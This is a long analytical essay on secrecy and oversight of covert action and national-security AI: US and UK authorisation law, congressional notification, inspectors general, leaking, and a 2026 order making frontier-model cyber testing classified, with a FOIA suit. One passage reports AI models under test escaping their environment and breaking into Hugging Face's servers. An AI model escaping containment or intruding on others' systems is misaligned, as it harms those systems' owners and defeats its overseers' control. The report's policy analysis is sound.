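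The boundary between friendly outreach and intelligence work is also unclear. Edward You, who became the FBI official best known among biologists, also held a counter-intelligence post at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Edward You Protected America From Bioterror* in Issues in Science and Technology. A scientist who talks to an outreach officer should assume that other parts of the government may learn what she said, though You's counter-intelligence role is no reason to distrust him.

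### Asking for covert action

An organisation that passes the four-question test is ready to give information. Asking a government to sabotage something is a much more serious step. The organisation could instead argue publicly for a general policy, as Yudkowsky did in his article about bombing rogue data centres. People could at least see that proposal and criticise it.

Gladstone has done some of each. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), its first report, was written under the $250,000 State Department contract. It recommended that Congress outlaw AI training runs above a set amount of computing power, TIME reported. Harris, Harris and Beall consulted more than 200 people, and the report's first page has a disclaimer that its views are not those of the US government. Gladstone published the proposal, so critics could answer it. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and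 International Studies, for instance, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt it.

The Harrises do not say whether the United States should launch a national project to build superintelligence, but their 2025 report says a successful one would have to "actively delay" China's progress, using some of the most powerful capabilities of the national security agencies. The next passage is blacked out in the public copy, and they randomised the length of the redactions so readers can't tell how much is missing. They told Perrigo that the full version had circulated in the White House (*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*).

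There are good reasons to hide the details of a data centre's weakness or a method of attack, but the redactions also prevent readers from judging the proposal. They can't tell how far the delaying effort would go beyond export controls, which the authors discuss openly, or whether anyone might die. The officials who saw the full text may have had good objections, but outsiders can't add to them.

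Harris and Harris acknowledge the main objection, that delaying China risks escalation, but answer that the present course risks it too, since China may sabotage an American company that gets close to superintelligence. They think that moving faster at home might not give the United States enough time to learn how to control such a system, and that a longer lead and better intelligence on China might even allow it to decide not to build one. They also want checks to stop any one person or group from controlling the technology. This is a serious argument, and it might persuade someone who fears loss of control more than they fear China.

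But it depends on cooperation being unavailable. The Harrises write that no national security professional they had spoken to took seriously the idea of cooperating with China or Russia on superintelligence. That may reflect whom they asked more than what was possible. Seventeen months later, the US and China agreed to a regular dialogue on AI. The dialogue has not limited anyone's project so far, but it shows how quickly experts' private opinions can go out of date. If those opinions had led to sabotage in the meantime, nobody could have undone the damage.

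The public would learn little about such a request from lobbying disclosures. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, registered lobbyists report each quarter their client, the issues they raised, the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted, and roughly how much money was involved. They don't have to name the officials they met or describe what they said. A person counts as a lobbyist only if the work is paid, involves more than one contact and takes up at least 20% of the time spent on that client over three months. Contacts with most career officials, including an ordinary CIA analyst, don't count. Written answers to an official's request for specific information and reports required by a federal contract don't count either.

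The Act also exempts any contact that a lobbyist could not report without unlawfully revealing secret information. So if an organisation discussed a classified operation with a senior official, the law might not let it disclose the meeting. Britain's register is narrower still. It covers only consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants for a client, so a charity's own staff don't appear in it.

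Other records can reveal more. TIME found the value of Gladstone's contract in public records. Political groups that spend on elections must disclose their donors, so filings may eventually show who paid for Americans for AI Safety, the campaign group that Gladstone's co-founder Mark Beall left to start. The firm announced a series of briefings and a policy guide for Congress, and the Harrises say they spoke to dozens of congressional offices for the 2025 report. A reader can learn from these sources that the meetings took place, who paid for some of the work, and what the firm chose to publish, but not whether anybody in a closed meeting asked for sabotage.

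### The argument among risk researchers

Researchers who worry about the same catastrophes have disagreed for years about whether to talk to security agencies at all. Leung and Baum (2018), in *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, debated the question at a conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was in favour of talking to them. He said officials had already heard that AI might take over the world and mostly dismissed the idea, so raising it would do little harm and little good. He preferred to tell them that AI can behave unpredictably, which is advice that would be hard to misuse, and to start with nuclear weapons, where they were already very cautious.

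Jade Leung, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted much more caution. She thought security agencies were more competent than many people assumed and tended to see any news about a powerful technology as a chance for national advantage. Even if a warning reached a thoughtful official, she doubted it would stay intact as it was passed up to someone who could act on it.

Later events support parts of both views. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, much as Leung might have feared. But ChatGPT and China's progress would probably have drawn officials' attention without risk researchers. Baum's point is stronger now that the president has set up a Super Intelligence Force, because a charity can hardly alert officials to an idea they already have. It could still alert them to a particular technique or a weakness in a rival's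 project, so Leung's caution remains good advice about specifics.

*EA is underestimating intelligence agencies and this is dangerous*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, gives a more alarming version of her view of the agencies' competence. It argues that outsiders judge agencies by the people they happen to meet, and that many former staff come from badly run offices with high turnover, while capable teams keep their people and their secrets. The writer worries that an agency might one day target campaigners, such as those who oppose research that makes viruses more dangerous. One reader thought Western agencies were no threat and wanted more effective altruists to work in national security.

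The point about who is visible is good and resembles the problem of counting only the covert operations that became public. But it shows only that outsiders know little about the hidden teams, which might be brilliant or as muddled as the rest. The post gives no case of an agency attacking a risk organisation. A cautious organisation might still protect its files and sources properly, which would be sensible even without this danger.

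Staff at AI companies have had to take sides on a more practical question, because agencies want to use their products. When Anthropic agreed in 2024 to supply its Claude models for US intelligence work through the data company Palantir, a safety researcher there defended the deal, arguing that anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously has to engage with the US government and that trying to keep it from using AI would not work. Anthropic's published terms allowed lawful foreign intelligence analysis but kept its bans on disinformation, weapons design and domestic surveillance. Critics replied that almost nobody outside could check whether agencies obeyed the terms. Some also pointed out that the people defending the deal were paid by Anthropic.

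An OpenAI researcher set a different limit in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal post about the company's contract with the US defence department. The researcher would have preferred to avoid weapons and spying, but welcomed terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. Because abuse is harder to detect in classified work, the researcher was glad that the contract had attracted so much scrutiny. The researcher also welcomed the decision not to work for now with the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, because their work is the most sensitive and it made sense to start with easier cases. OpenAI's leaders had promised to announce any change to that decision publicly. Journalists and employees could hold them to that promise more easily than they could find out how officials used a model in secret.

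## Who authorises covert action, and who checks it?

Journalists can't follow a secret operation the way they can follow a company's public promises, so the law leaves most of the checking to people inside government. Suppose the six researchers report the foreign laboratory, analysts conclude it is making a dangerous pathogen, and the US president wants the CIA to sabotage its equipment without anyone learning who did it. The people who could object are the government's lawyers, at most a few dozen legislators and, usually much later, an inspector general.

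### A sabotage operation under American law

The CIA can't spend money on the operation until the president has issued a finding. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must determine that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The finding must name every department that will take a significant part, and specify whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will help or pay. In an emergency the president can approve the operation before the finding is written, but officials must record the decision at the time and write the finding within 48 hours. A finding can't approve something that has already happened, or authorise a breach of the Constitution or any US statute. It can authorise a breach of foreign law, and sabotage would almost certainly be a crime in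 the country where the laboratory is.

The law does not require the finding to include the evidence. If analysts thought there was only a 27% chance that the laboratory was dangerous, the president could sign the finding without recording that number or any estimate of how many people might be hurt. Various administrations have had a group of lawyers from several departments review draft findings, as the law professor Ashley Deeks explains in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023). But the lawyers' job is to decide whether the operation is legal, and they may be unable to tell whether the analysts are right about the biology.

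The president must also inform Congress. The table shows how much depends on the route he chooses.

| Route | Who hears | When |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finding | All members of the House and Senate intelligence committees | Before the operation starts |
| Restricted finding | The "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each house and on each intelligence committee | Before the operation starts |
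| Finding without prior notice | The intelligence committees | Afterwards, "in a timely fashion" |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | The armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours after the operation |

None of these legislators can veto the operation, because the U.S. Code does not require the committees' approval before it starts. Members who object can complain to the president or try to cut off the money later, but secrecy rules normally prevent them from telling voters why they object.

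The president can restrict a finding to the Gang of Eight in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests". He must give his reasons in writing and provide the other committee members with a general description of the finding. After 180 days he must either let them see it or explain again why they can't, and there is no limit on how many times he can renew the restriction. The few legislators who are told may be unable to judge what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of a handful of legislators who knew about a secret surveillance programme, told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he felt unable to evaluate it fully, since he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. A senator told about the pathogen laboratory on the same terms would be unable to consult a biologist about the risks.

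A president who gives no prior notice of a covert action must tell the committees in a "timely" fashion and explain why they were not told beforehand, but the law does not define "timely". George H. W. Bush, who signed the present rules in 1991, said he expected to tell the committees within a few days but claimed a constitutional right to wait longer.

The largest gap in these rules may be for military operations. Congress exempts traditional military activities from the finding requirement, but DeVine points out that no statute defines them. If the president gave the job to a military cyber unit, the Pentagon might not tell the intelligence committees. Legislators complained in 2009 that the Pentagon was labelling secret intelligence-gathering as preparation for battle when it had only the slightest connection to any future operation. As a result, the intelligence committees often missed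 it, and the defence committees could not be expected to oversee work outside their remit.

Finally, the ban on covert action meant to influence American politics, policy, opinion or media depends on what officials intend. If the CIA planted a story blaming the damage on a careless technician in a foreign newspaper, American scientists might read and believe it. Officials who had wanted to fool only the laboratory's government could argue that they had obeyed the law.

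### Britain relies on a minister's signature

In Britain the foreign secretary would normally decide. Section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994 protects people from criminal and civil liability in Britain for acts abroad that a secretary of state has authorised. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the work of SIS or GCHQ, and that their nature and likely consequences are reasonable. An authorisation usually lasts six months, and the minister can renew it. American law has no explicit test of reasonable consequences, but the British minister does not have to notify a parliamentary committee.

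Judicial commissioners, who are current or former senior judges, must approve many surveillance warrants before they take effect. GCHQ would need this approval to intercept the laboratory's phone calls, but SIS would not need it to wreck the laboratory's equipment under section 7. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the judicial commissioners, can review the section 7 authorisation afterwards.

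The UK Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine past operations of significant national interest. It generally can't examine a current one unless the prime minister agrees, and ministers can withhold sensitive information. When it investigated Britain's part in the mistreatment of detainees after 2001, the government would not let it question several officers. The committee ended the inquiry in 2018, saying it could not do the job properly on those terms.

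A covert action may have no signed authorisation to check. In 2004 SIS helped the CIA deliver a Libyan dissident, Abdel Hakim Belhaj, and his pregnant wife to Muammar Gaddafi's government. The British role came out in 2011, when researchers found letters in an abandoned office in Tripoli. Prosecutors later said a senior British official had sought political authority for some of his actions, but not through a formal written process. They decided not to charge him.

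### What American officials hid from Congress

Before 1974, no law required an American president to sign anything authorising a covert action. That December, the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate. The committee found that the CIA had opened more than 200,000 letters and had been involved in at least eight plots to kill Fidel Castro. It could not establish whether presidents had ordered the plots, because officials had discussed them so vaguely that a president could deny knowing about them.

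The committee also investigated a hidden stock of shellfish poison at the CIA. President Nixon had ordered the destruction of the country's toxin weapons in 1970, but someone there kept about 11 grams of the poison, enough to kill thousands of people. For five years, neither Nixon nor Congress knew that his order had not been fully carried out. The agency's leaders found the poison in a storeroom in 1975 and told the committee.

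Congress created permanent intelligence committees after Church's inquiry, but officials could still hide operations from them. In 1985 and 1986 President Reagan's staff secretly sold missiles to Iran to try to free American hostages in Lebanon. They used some of the profit to arm the contras, rebels in Nicaragua, after Congress had cut off military aid to them. In December 1985 Reagan signed a finding to approve a shipment that the CIA had already helped to deliver. John Poindexter, his national security adviser, later destroyed the finding. In a second finding, on 17 January 1986, Reagan authorised more sales and told officials not to inform Congress.

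A few months later the CIA's director, William Casey, promised to notify the Senate committee's leaders before an operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). He did not tell them about the missile sales to Iran. Congress learned of the sales in November, after a Lebanese magazine reported them. Nicaraguan soldiers had already shot down a plane carrying weapons to the contras and captured an American on board.

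Eleven people pleaded guilty or were convicted over the Iran-Contra affair, but appeal courts overturned two of the convictions, and President Bush pardoned six people in 1992. The 1991 law responded quite specifically to the affair by banning retrospective findings and requiring presidents to disclose the use of outside helpers, but it could not make officials obey.

The CIA's detention programme began under an authorisation that President George W. Bush signed in September 2001. From 2002 its officers used waterboarding and other brutal methods on prisoners at secret sites. Until September 2006 the agency described these methods to only a few congressional leaders. The other members of the Senate intelligence committee learned of them on the day Bush announced the programme to the public. Officials disagreed about whether the programme was legally covert action. The Federation of American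 Scientists noted that Dennis Blair, as director of national intelligence, told senators that it was not, and that briefings on it should not have been restricted to the Gang of Eight. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, appeared to contradict him.

The Washington Post exposed the CIA's secret prisons in 2005. The Senate committee began to look more closely after The New York Times reported in 2007 that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Its staff examined more than six million pages. Their summary, published in December 2014, concluded that the brutal methods were not an effective way to get intelligence, and that the CIA had repeatedly misled the White House, the Justice Department and Congress. By the CIA's own standards, at least 26 of the 119 known prisoners should not have been held. The agency admitted serious mistakes but maintained that the interrogations had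 produced useful intelligence. Republican members complained that the staff had not interviewed the officers involved.

The staff had to work on computers the CIA supplied, with part of the network reserved for them. There they found an internal CIA review that supported many of their criticisms. CIA officers thought the staff should not have it, and in January 2014 they searched the committee's part of the network. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, revealed the search in a Senate speech in March. John Brennan, the CIA's director, denied that the agency had hacked the Senate. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access, and Brennan apologised. A review board that he had appointed later recommended no punishment.

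Much of this came to light through reporters and a plane crash before the committees uncovered it. These cases don't prove that oversight usually fails, because when a committee quietly talks a president out of a bad operation, there is no scandal to study. Still, "Congress has been briefed" is weak reassurance without knowing how many members were briefed, how much they were told and whether it was true.

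### The double black box

In each of these cases investigators could at least ask a person why he made a decision. Deeks argues in *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security piece previewing her 2025 book of the same name, that AI will take away some of that ability. Secrecy already makes national security decisions a black box to outsiders. The AI systems that agencies increasingly use are a second box inside the first, because users and even programmers often can't tell why a system gave a particular answer.

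Suppose an AI system had picked out the foreign laboratory from thousands of satellite images. The analyst could not fully explain the choice to the lawyer who reviewed the finding. The lawyer would struggle to learn what data the system had been trained on, especially if a contractor had trained it. Legislators might not know that anyone had used AI, so they would not ask about it. If the laboratory turned out to be harmless, it would be hard to say who had made the mistake.

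In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from the book, Deeks argues, without assuming that officials are dishonest or incompetent, that secrecy reduces the number of people who work on a policy, which can make the policy worse and help officials hide their errors. She gives the example of the Gulf of Tonkin incident in 1964, when the White House told Congress that North Vietnam had attacked American ships, although the attack had not happened.

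Deeks's main remedy borrows from covert-action law. Before an agency used a high-risk AI tool, the president would sign an "AI Determination". High-risk tools would be those that could cause deaths, or that could seriously damage foreign relations if exposed. In the determination, the president would describe the tool, name the agencies allowed to use it, and conclude that it was necessary and lawful and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Congress would be told of the determination soon afterwards and would receive reports of significant failures. Deeks would also forbid high-risk uses that were very likely to influence American opinion by accident, which would close the gap in the present ban that permits the planted newspaper story.

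The book also proposes a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, a joint congressional committee on AI, and an expert oversight board. Deeks hopes that allies and technology companies will restrain the government, since it needs their help. According to Carnegie Mellon University, she emphasises procedure because people usually find it easier to agree on than substance. The Institute for Law & AI would go further by requiring the government to get Congress's approval before using AI in certain high-risk areas.

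Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, welcomes reports to Congress but sees a problem with using covert-action law as a model. The law assumes that a president can approve operations one at a time, but an AI system on a battlefield may run all day, so a single signature could approve thousands of decisions the president never saw. Patel also doubts that legislators have the expertise to judge such systems, or that AI companies will restrain agencies while urging them to use more AI.

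Deeks has also become more pessimistic about the companies, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. On the same panel, the law professor Martin Lederman said intelligence officials must now give the president the intelligence he wants or lose their jobs, which would stop government lawyers from acting as a check. He also questioned whether accurate AI would differ in kind from the secret techniques agencies already use.

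Congress would learn from an AI Determination that a tool exists, but not why it flagged a particular laboratory. Legislators may not need that explanation if they can learn how often the tool is wrong. They could ask how many of the sites it flagged in tests were dangerous, and what share of dangerous sites it missed. Deeks expects the court that authorises foreign intelligence surveillance to ask for error rates, and Patel thinks Congress may have to require them. But there may be too few known laboratories making catastrophic pathogens to measure an error rate reliably.

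### Complaints and weakened watchdogs

Overseers who don't know what to ask depend on insiders to tell them. An American intelligence employee can take a serious complaint to an inspector general, an internal watchdog who decides whether it is credible and counts as an "urgent concern". The employee can also go to the intelligence committees, but must first get instructions from the office of the director of national intelligence on how to send secret material safely. This gives that office some control over complaints about the director.

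In May 2025 an employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence. It alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. According to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026), the acting inspector general found in June that the first allegation did not appear credible and that she could not assess the second. The employee still wanted to tell Congress, so the inspector general's office asked at least once a month for the security instructions needed to do so. The Gang of Eight got access to the complaint in February 2026, just as The Wall Street Journal revealed that it existed.

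The report concerned a call between two foreigners about someone close to President Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. The employee's lawyer said that Gabbard had taken a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and blocked the usual distribution. The delay may have had innocent causes. The inspector general, Christopher Fox, attributed it to complicated classification, a 43-day government shutdown and the wait for Senate confirmations. Gabbard said she had not known about the problem.

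Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House committee, called the coverage a smear, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said he couldn't judge the complaint because the copy he saw was heavily redacted. Even if the complaint was baseless, an employee who had followed the rules waited more than eight months for a handful of legislators to see it, and with that delay a warning about an imminent sabotage operation would have arrived far too late.

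Fox used to work for Gabbard, which gives outsiders a reason to doubt his independence even if he acted properly. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general across the government and that his administration put a hold on money for the council that coordinates them. Congress's auditors have also found flaws in how the system handles misconduct by inspectors general. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted pages. These losses matter for covert action because legislators often rely on an inspector general to establish the facts, as they did after the CIA searched the Senate committee's computers.

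Deeks's expert board might resemble the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism programmes, though it would not normally examine an act of sabotage. The oversight board has only one of its five members left. Trump removed its Democratic members in January 2025. Two of them sued and won in May, but in July the D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended that ruling while the government appealed. The appeal was then put on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). In November 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyer told the appeal court that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the president (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026).

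The one-member board still publishes, and in spring 2026 it issued a staff report on Section 702, the law that allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) praised the report, pointing out that FBI searches for information about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) objected that "sensitive" searches, which involve journalists and political or religious groups, had more than tripled in a year. He also said the report left out a secret interpretation of the law that the board had covered in a classified annex in 2023. Both sets of numbers could be right. A full board might have reached the same conclusions, but its other members could have published a dissent.

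### Should insiders expose a secret AI project?

An insider who gets nowhere through official channels may go to the press. This is a serious legal risk, because neither American nor British secrecy law gives leakers a general public-interest defence. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The intelligence committees already knew about the programme, but most of the public did not. Congress ended it in 2015. Snowden still faces criminal charges in the United States and lives in Russia.

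*Snowdenizing UFAI*, a post on the rationalist forum LessWrong, suggests using Snowden's example to slow secret work on "unfriendly" AI, meaning a powerful system whose goals are not safe for humanity. AI researchers would sign a pledge to fight unsafe projects through internal channels, through outside allies or "even by revealing the risks to the public". The post puts less weight on the leaks than on managers' fear of them. If managers knew that many talented researchers had signed, they would trust their staff less, vet recruits more slowly and add rules about who could open which files, all of which would delay the project.

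Readers soon objected that an agency could hire people who had not signed, so the pledge might remove from the project the people who worried most about safety. The writer answered that only a few exceptional people could build such a system, so an agency could not do without them. That was a guess about the future of the field, and the argument weakens if thousands of people can do the work. Another reader pointed out that a country whose scientists were less inclined to leak would gain an advantage, which its rivals could use as an excuse to hurry.

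A leak might also increase the danger. One commenter expected a government to respond by speeding up its work and hiding it better, much as Iraq did after the raid on Osirak. Managers who feared leaks would probably tell fewer people what the system could do, so fewer critics could notice a dangerous fault. A careless leaker might also reveal how to build the system. Leakers can reduce that risk by describing the danger and leaving out the method, though outsiders may then find the warning harder to believe.

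It is also unclear whether managers have much to fear from leaks. A commenter estimated that only 10 or 20 people had leaked for ethical reasons in two decades, when about five million Americans held security clearances. Twenty leakers would be one for every 250,000 people with a clearance. But most of those people never see anything they would want to expose, so this rate is a poor guide to what someone would do after finding a threat to humanity.

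Another commenter, who lacked the skills to work on AI, suggested that people like him should instead promise money to anyone who suffered a great personal loss for exposing a dangerous project. The money would not keep a leaker out of prison. But researchers would not have to declare their views in advance, so an agency could not use a list of signatories to decide whom to exclude.

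## What happened when the United States made AI safety testing secret?

A request under the Freedom of Information Act is a safer way than a leak to seek information about how the US government tests AI. Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records and sue if it refuses. On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the rules officials follow when reviewing powerful AI models before release. Twelve weeks later the government answered that it had found 60 pages and would not release any of them.

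Those rules come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. They belong with classified testing, a much less extreme form of secret action than sabotage.

### What the order covers

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified benchmark that tests how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. In the same period, officials had to choose the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials, including the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers "as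 appropriate".

The second was a voluntary framework for dealing with AI companies. A company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. If the model does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to get the model early too. The partners might include a bank or a power company, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before criminals have anything similar.

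Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners. Several news reports instead say that they come before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model before everyone else. If a company gave the NSA a model on 1 March, the partners could receive it on 31 March and everyone else months later.

The order concerns hacking, not existential risk in general. A model that was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, even if it could work out how the six researchers' two techniques fit together and was very useful to someone making a pathogen. The order also does not call for tests of whether a model deceives its developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as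 defending against cyber attacks. President Biden's 2023 order had covered more of AI safety, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The risk of AI hacking overlaps with the risk of AI escaping human control. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A system that had escaped human control would probably need the same skills, so a test of hacking ability could give some warning of that danger. It would not reveal whether the model was inclined to use those skills.

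The NSA is a sensible choice to judge models' hacking ability because it employs many hacking experts, but it also breaks into foreign computers to collect intelligence. If a test shows that a model can break into widely used software, the agency could tell the software's maker about the flaw or keep it for its own use. The order favours telling the maker, since it also set up a clearinghouse to find flaws and distribute repairs. But three days later, Trump signed a memorandum on making the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The government was testing AI models as a possible danger while trying to get more of them for its own national security staff, and outsiders cannot see how it balances these aims.

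### The civilian testers

The best-known federal tester of AI had been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department. In September 2025 and May 2026, it published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and warned of serious security flaws in some of them. Businesses could read these reports before choosing a model.

On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supported the NSA's role but asked that CAISI be allowed to keep working alongside it and to publish its research where possible. He argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, including those trying to avoid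 unsafe Chinese models. Budd relied on press reports, so his letter doesn't independently confirm the instruction, but it shows that the idea worried a senator from the president's own party.

The earlier system was only partly open. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements did not provide for public reporting on the tests, and that some leading companies had not signed one. CAISI had been free to publish but had no duty to. If the reports about the instruction are right, it lost that freedom within days of the order.

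### How voluntary is the framework?

Trump stated in the order that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for new AI models. The White House had also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models at all. The law firm King & Spalding quotes the White House as saying that such oversight would be "government overreach" and would harm free speech and innovation.

According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, and within 90 minutes the company had suspended access worldwide to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau first let a limited group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all its controls on both models on 30 June. It relied on export-control powers, not on the voluntary framework, which did not exist yet. But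 any company deciding whether to cooperate would have noticed that the department could act against one that had not volunteered. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might look at how the episode affects companies' willingness to comply.

On 14 July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House did not say which companies were taking part or on what terms.

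An official confirmed on 3 August that the Trump administration had finished its AI framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not say when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed them on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

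At that briefing, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that they also promised a public event later in the month to promote it. Some people in the industry worried that companies not at the briefing would not volunteer, because they did not know what they would be agreeing to. This is a practical problem even for supporters of secret testing, because a voluntary system misses any dangerous model whose developer does not take part.

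### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy sent its request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms they had accepted and the legal authority for the arrangement. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold.

Protect Democracy also asked the agencies to hurry. Developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so any delay meant more decisions under rules the public had not read. The group wanted Congress to see how GOLD EAGLE worked before voting on whether to renew a 2015 law, due to expire on 30 September, that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. An official had said that the programme would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law.

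The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office asked Protect Democracy to resubmit its request by another route, and the other two did not respond in time to the request for faster processing. The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order the records released by the end of the month.

In the two sides' joint report to the court on 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms that companies had received, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority. The government replied on 30 October with a letter and a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. The table is based on *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026),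 an account of both documents by Bot Mutiny, a small news site.

| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

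Exemption 1 covers classified national security information. Exemption 3 covers information protected by another statute, in this case the same 2015 law that Protect Democracy had wanted legislators to consider. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and the government says the names of the trusted partners come from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. Exemption 5 covers legal advice, presidential communications and discussions that lead up to a decision.

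The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite the September agreement. The refusal may not have broken that agreement, because agreeing on which records to look for does not normally stop an agency from claiming exemptions once it has found them.

The claim that the framework is classified is harder to understand. On 3 August a White House official, explaining why it would stay private, said that although things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Twelve weeks later the government claimed that releasing any of it could cause "grave damage to national security". The official may have been speaking loosely, or the seven pages may describe parts of the classified benchmark. Officials may also have classified the document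 afterwards. American rules allow this even after someone has requested the document, but only under the direction of a senior official.

Exemption 5's protection for discussions before a decision fits the draft order much better than a framework that officials called final. The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents too, so the government may still win on that ground. The law also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government says none of the 60 pages contains such a part. A judge can check that claim by reading the records in private.

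Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims by 6 November, and no news outlet seems to have reported one since. For now, those claims and Protect Democracy's view that the public is entitled to the records are each only one side's argument.

Even so, the index revealed more than officials had said in public. The messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore clearing organisations for early access before they had finished the written rules. This fits an allegation in the complaint that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to partners the government had vetted. Protect Democracy made that allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes is true but does not know directly. The index does not name the companies, so it can't confirm or refute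 the allegation.

The index also lists nothing described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. There may have been no written terms, or the search may have missed them.

### What needs to be secret?

The government has a good argument for hiding the tests themselves. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. There is also a scientific reason for secrecy, since public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do well because it has seen the answers.

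Companies also have reasons to want secrecy. They are unlikely to lend the government an unreleased model if rivals can read the test results. If the names of trusted partners were public, thieves could use them to find a copy of a powerful hacking tool. Supporters of the order, such as the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), think the government benefits from an "early look" at powerful models, which it might not get without confidentiality.

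But these arguments apply to different parts of the system, and some parts need much less protection than others.

| What the government keeps secret | Best reason for hiding it | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The test tasks | Adversaries could learn what the government can detect, and models could learn the answers | Whether the tasks work |
| The threshold | A developer could aim just below it | Whether officials apply the same standard to every company |
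| The trusted partners | Thieves could target them, and the names come from private customer lists | Whether officials favour friends or punish critics |
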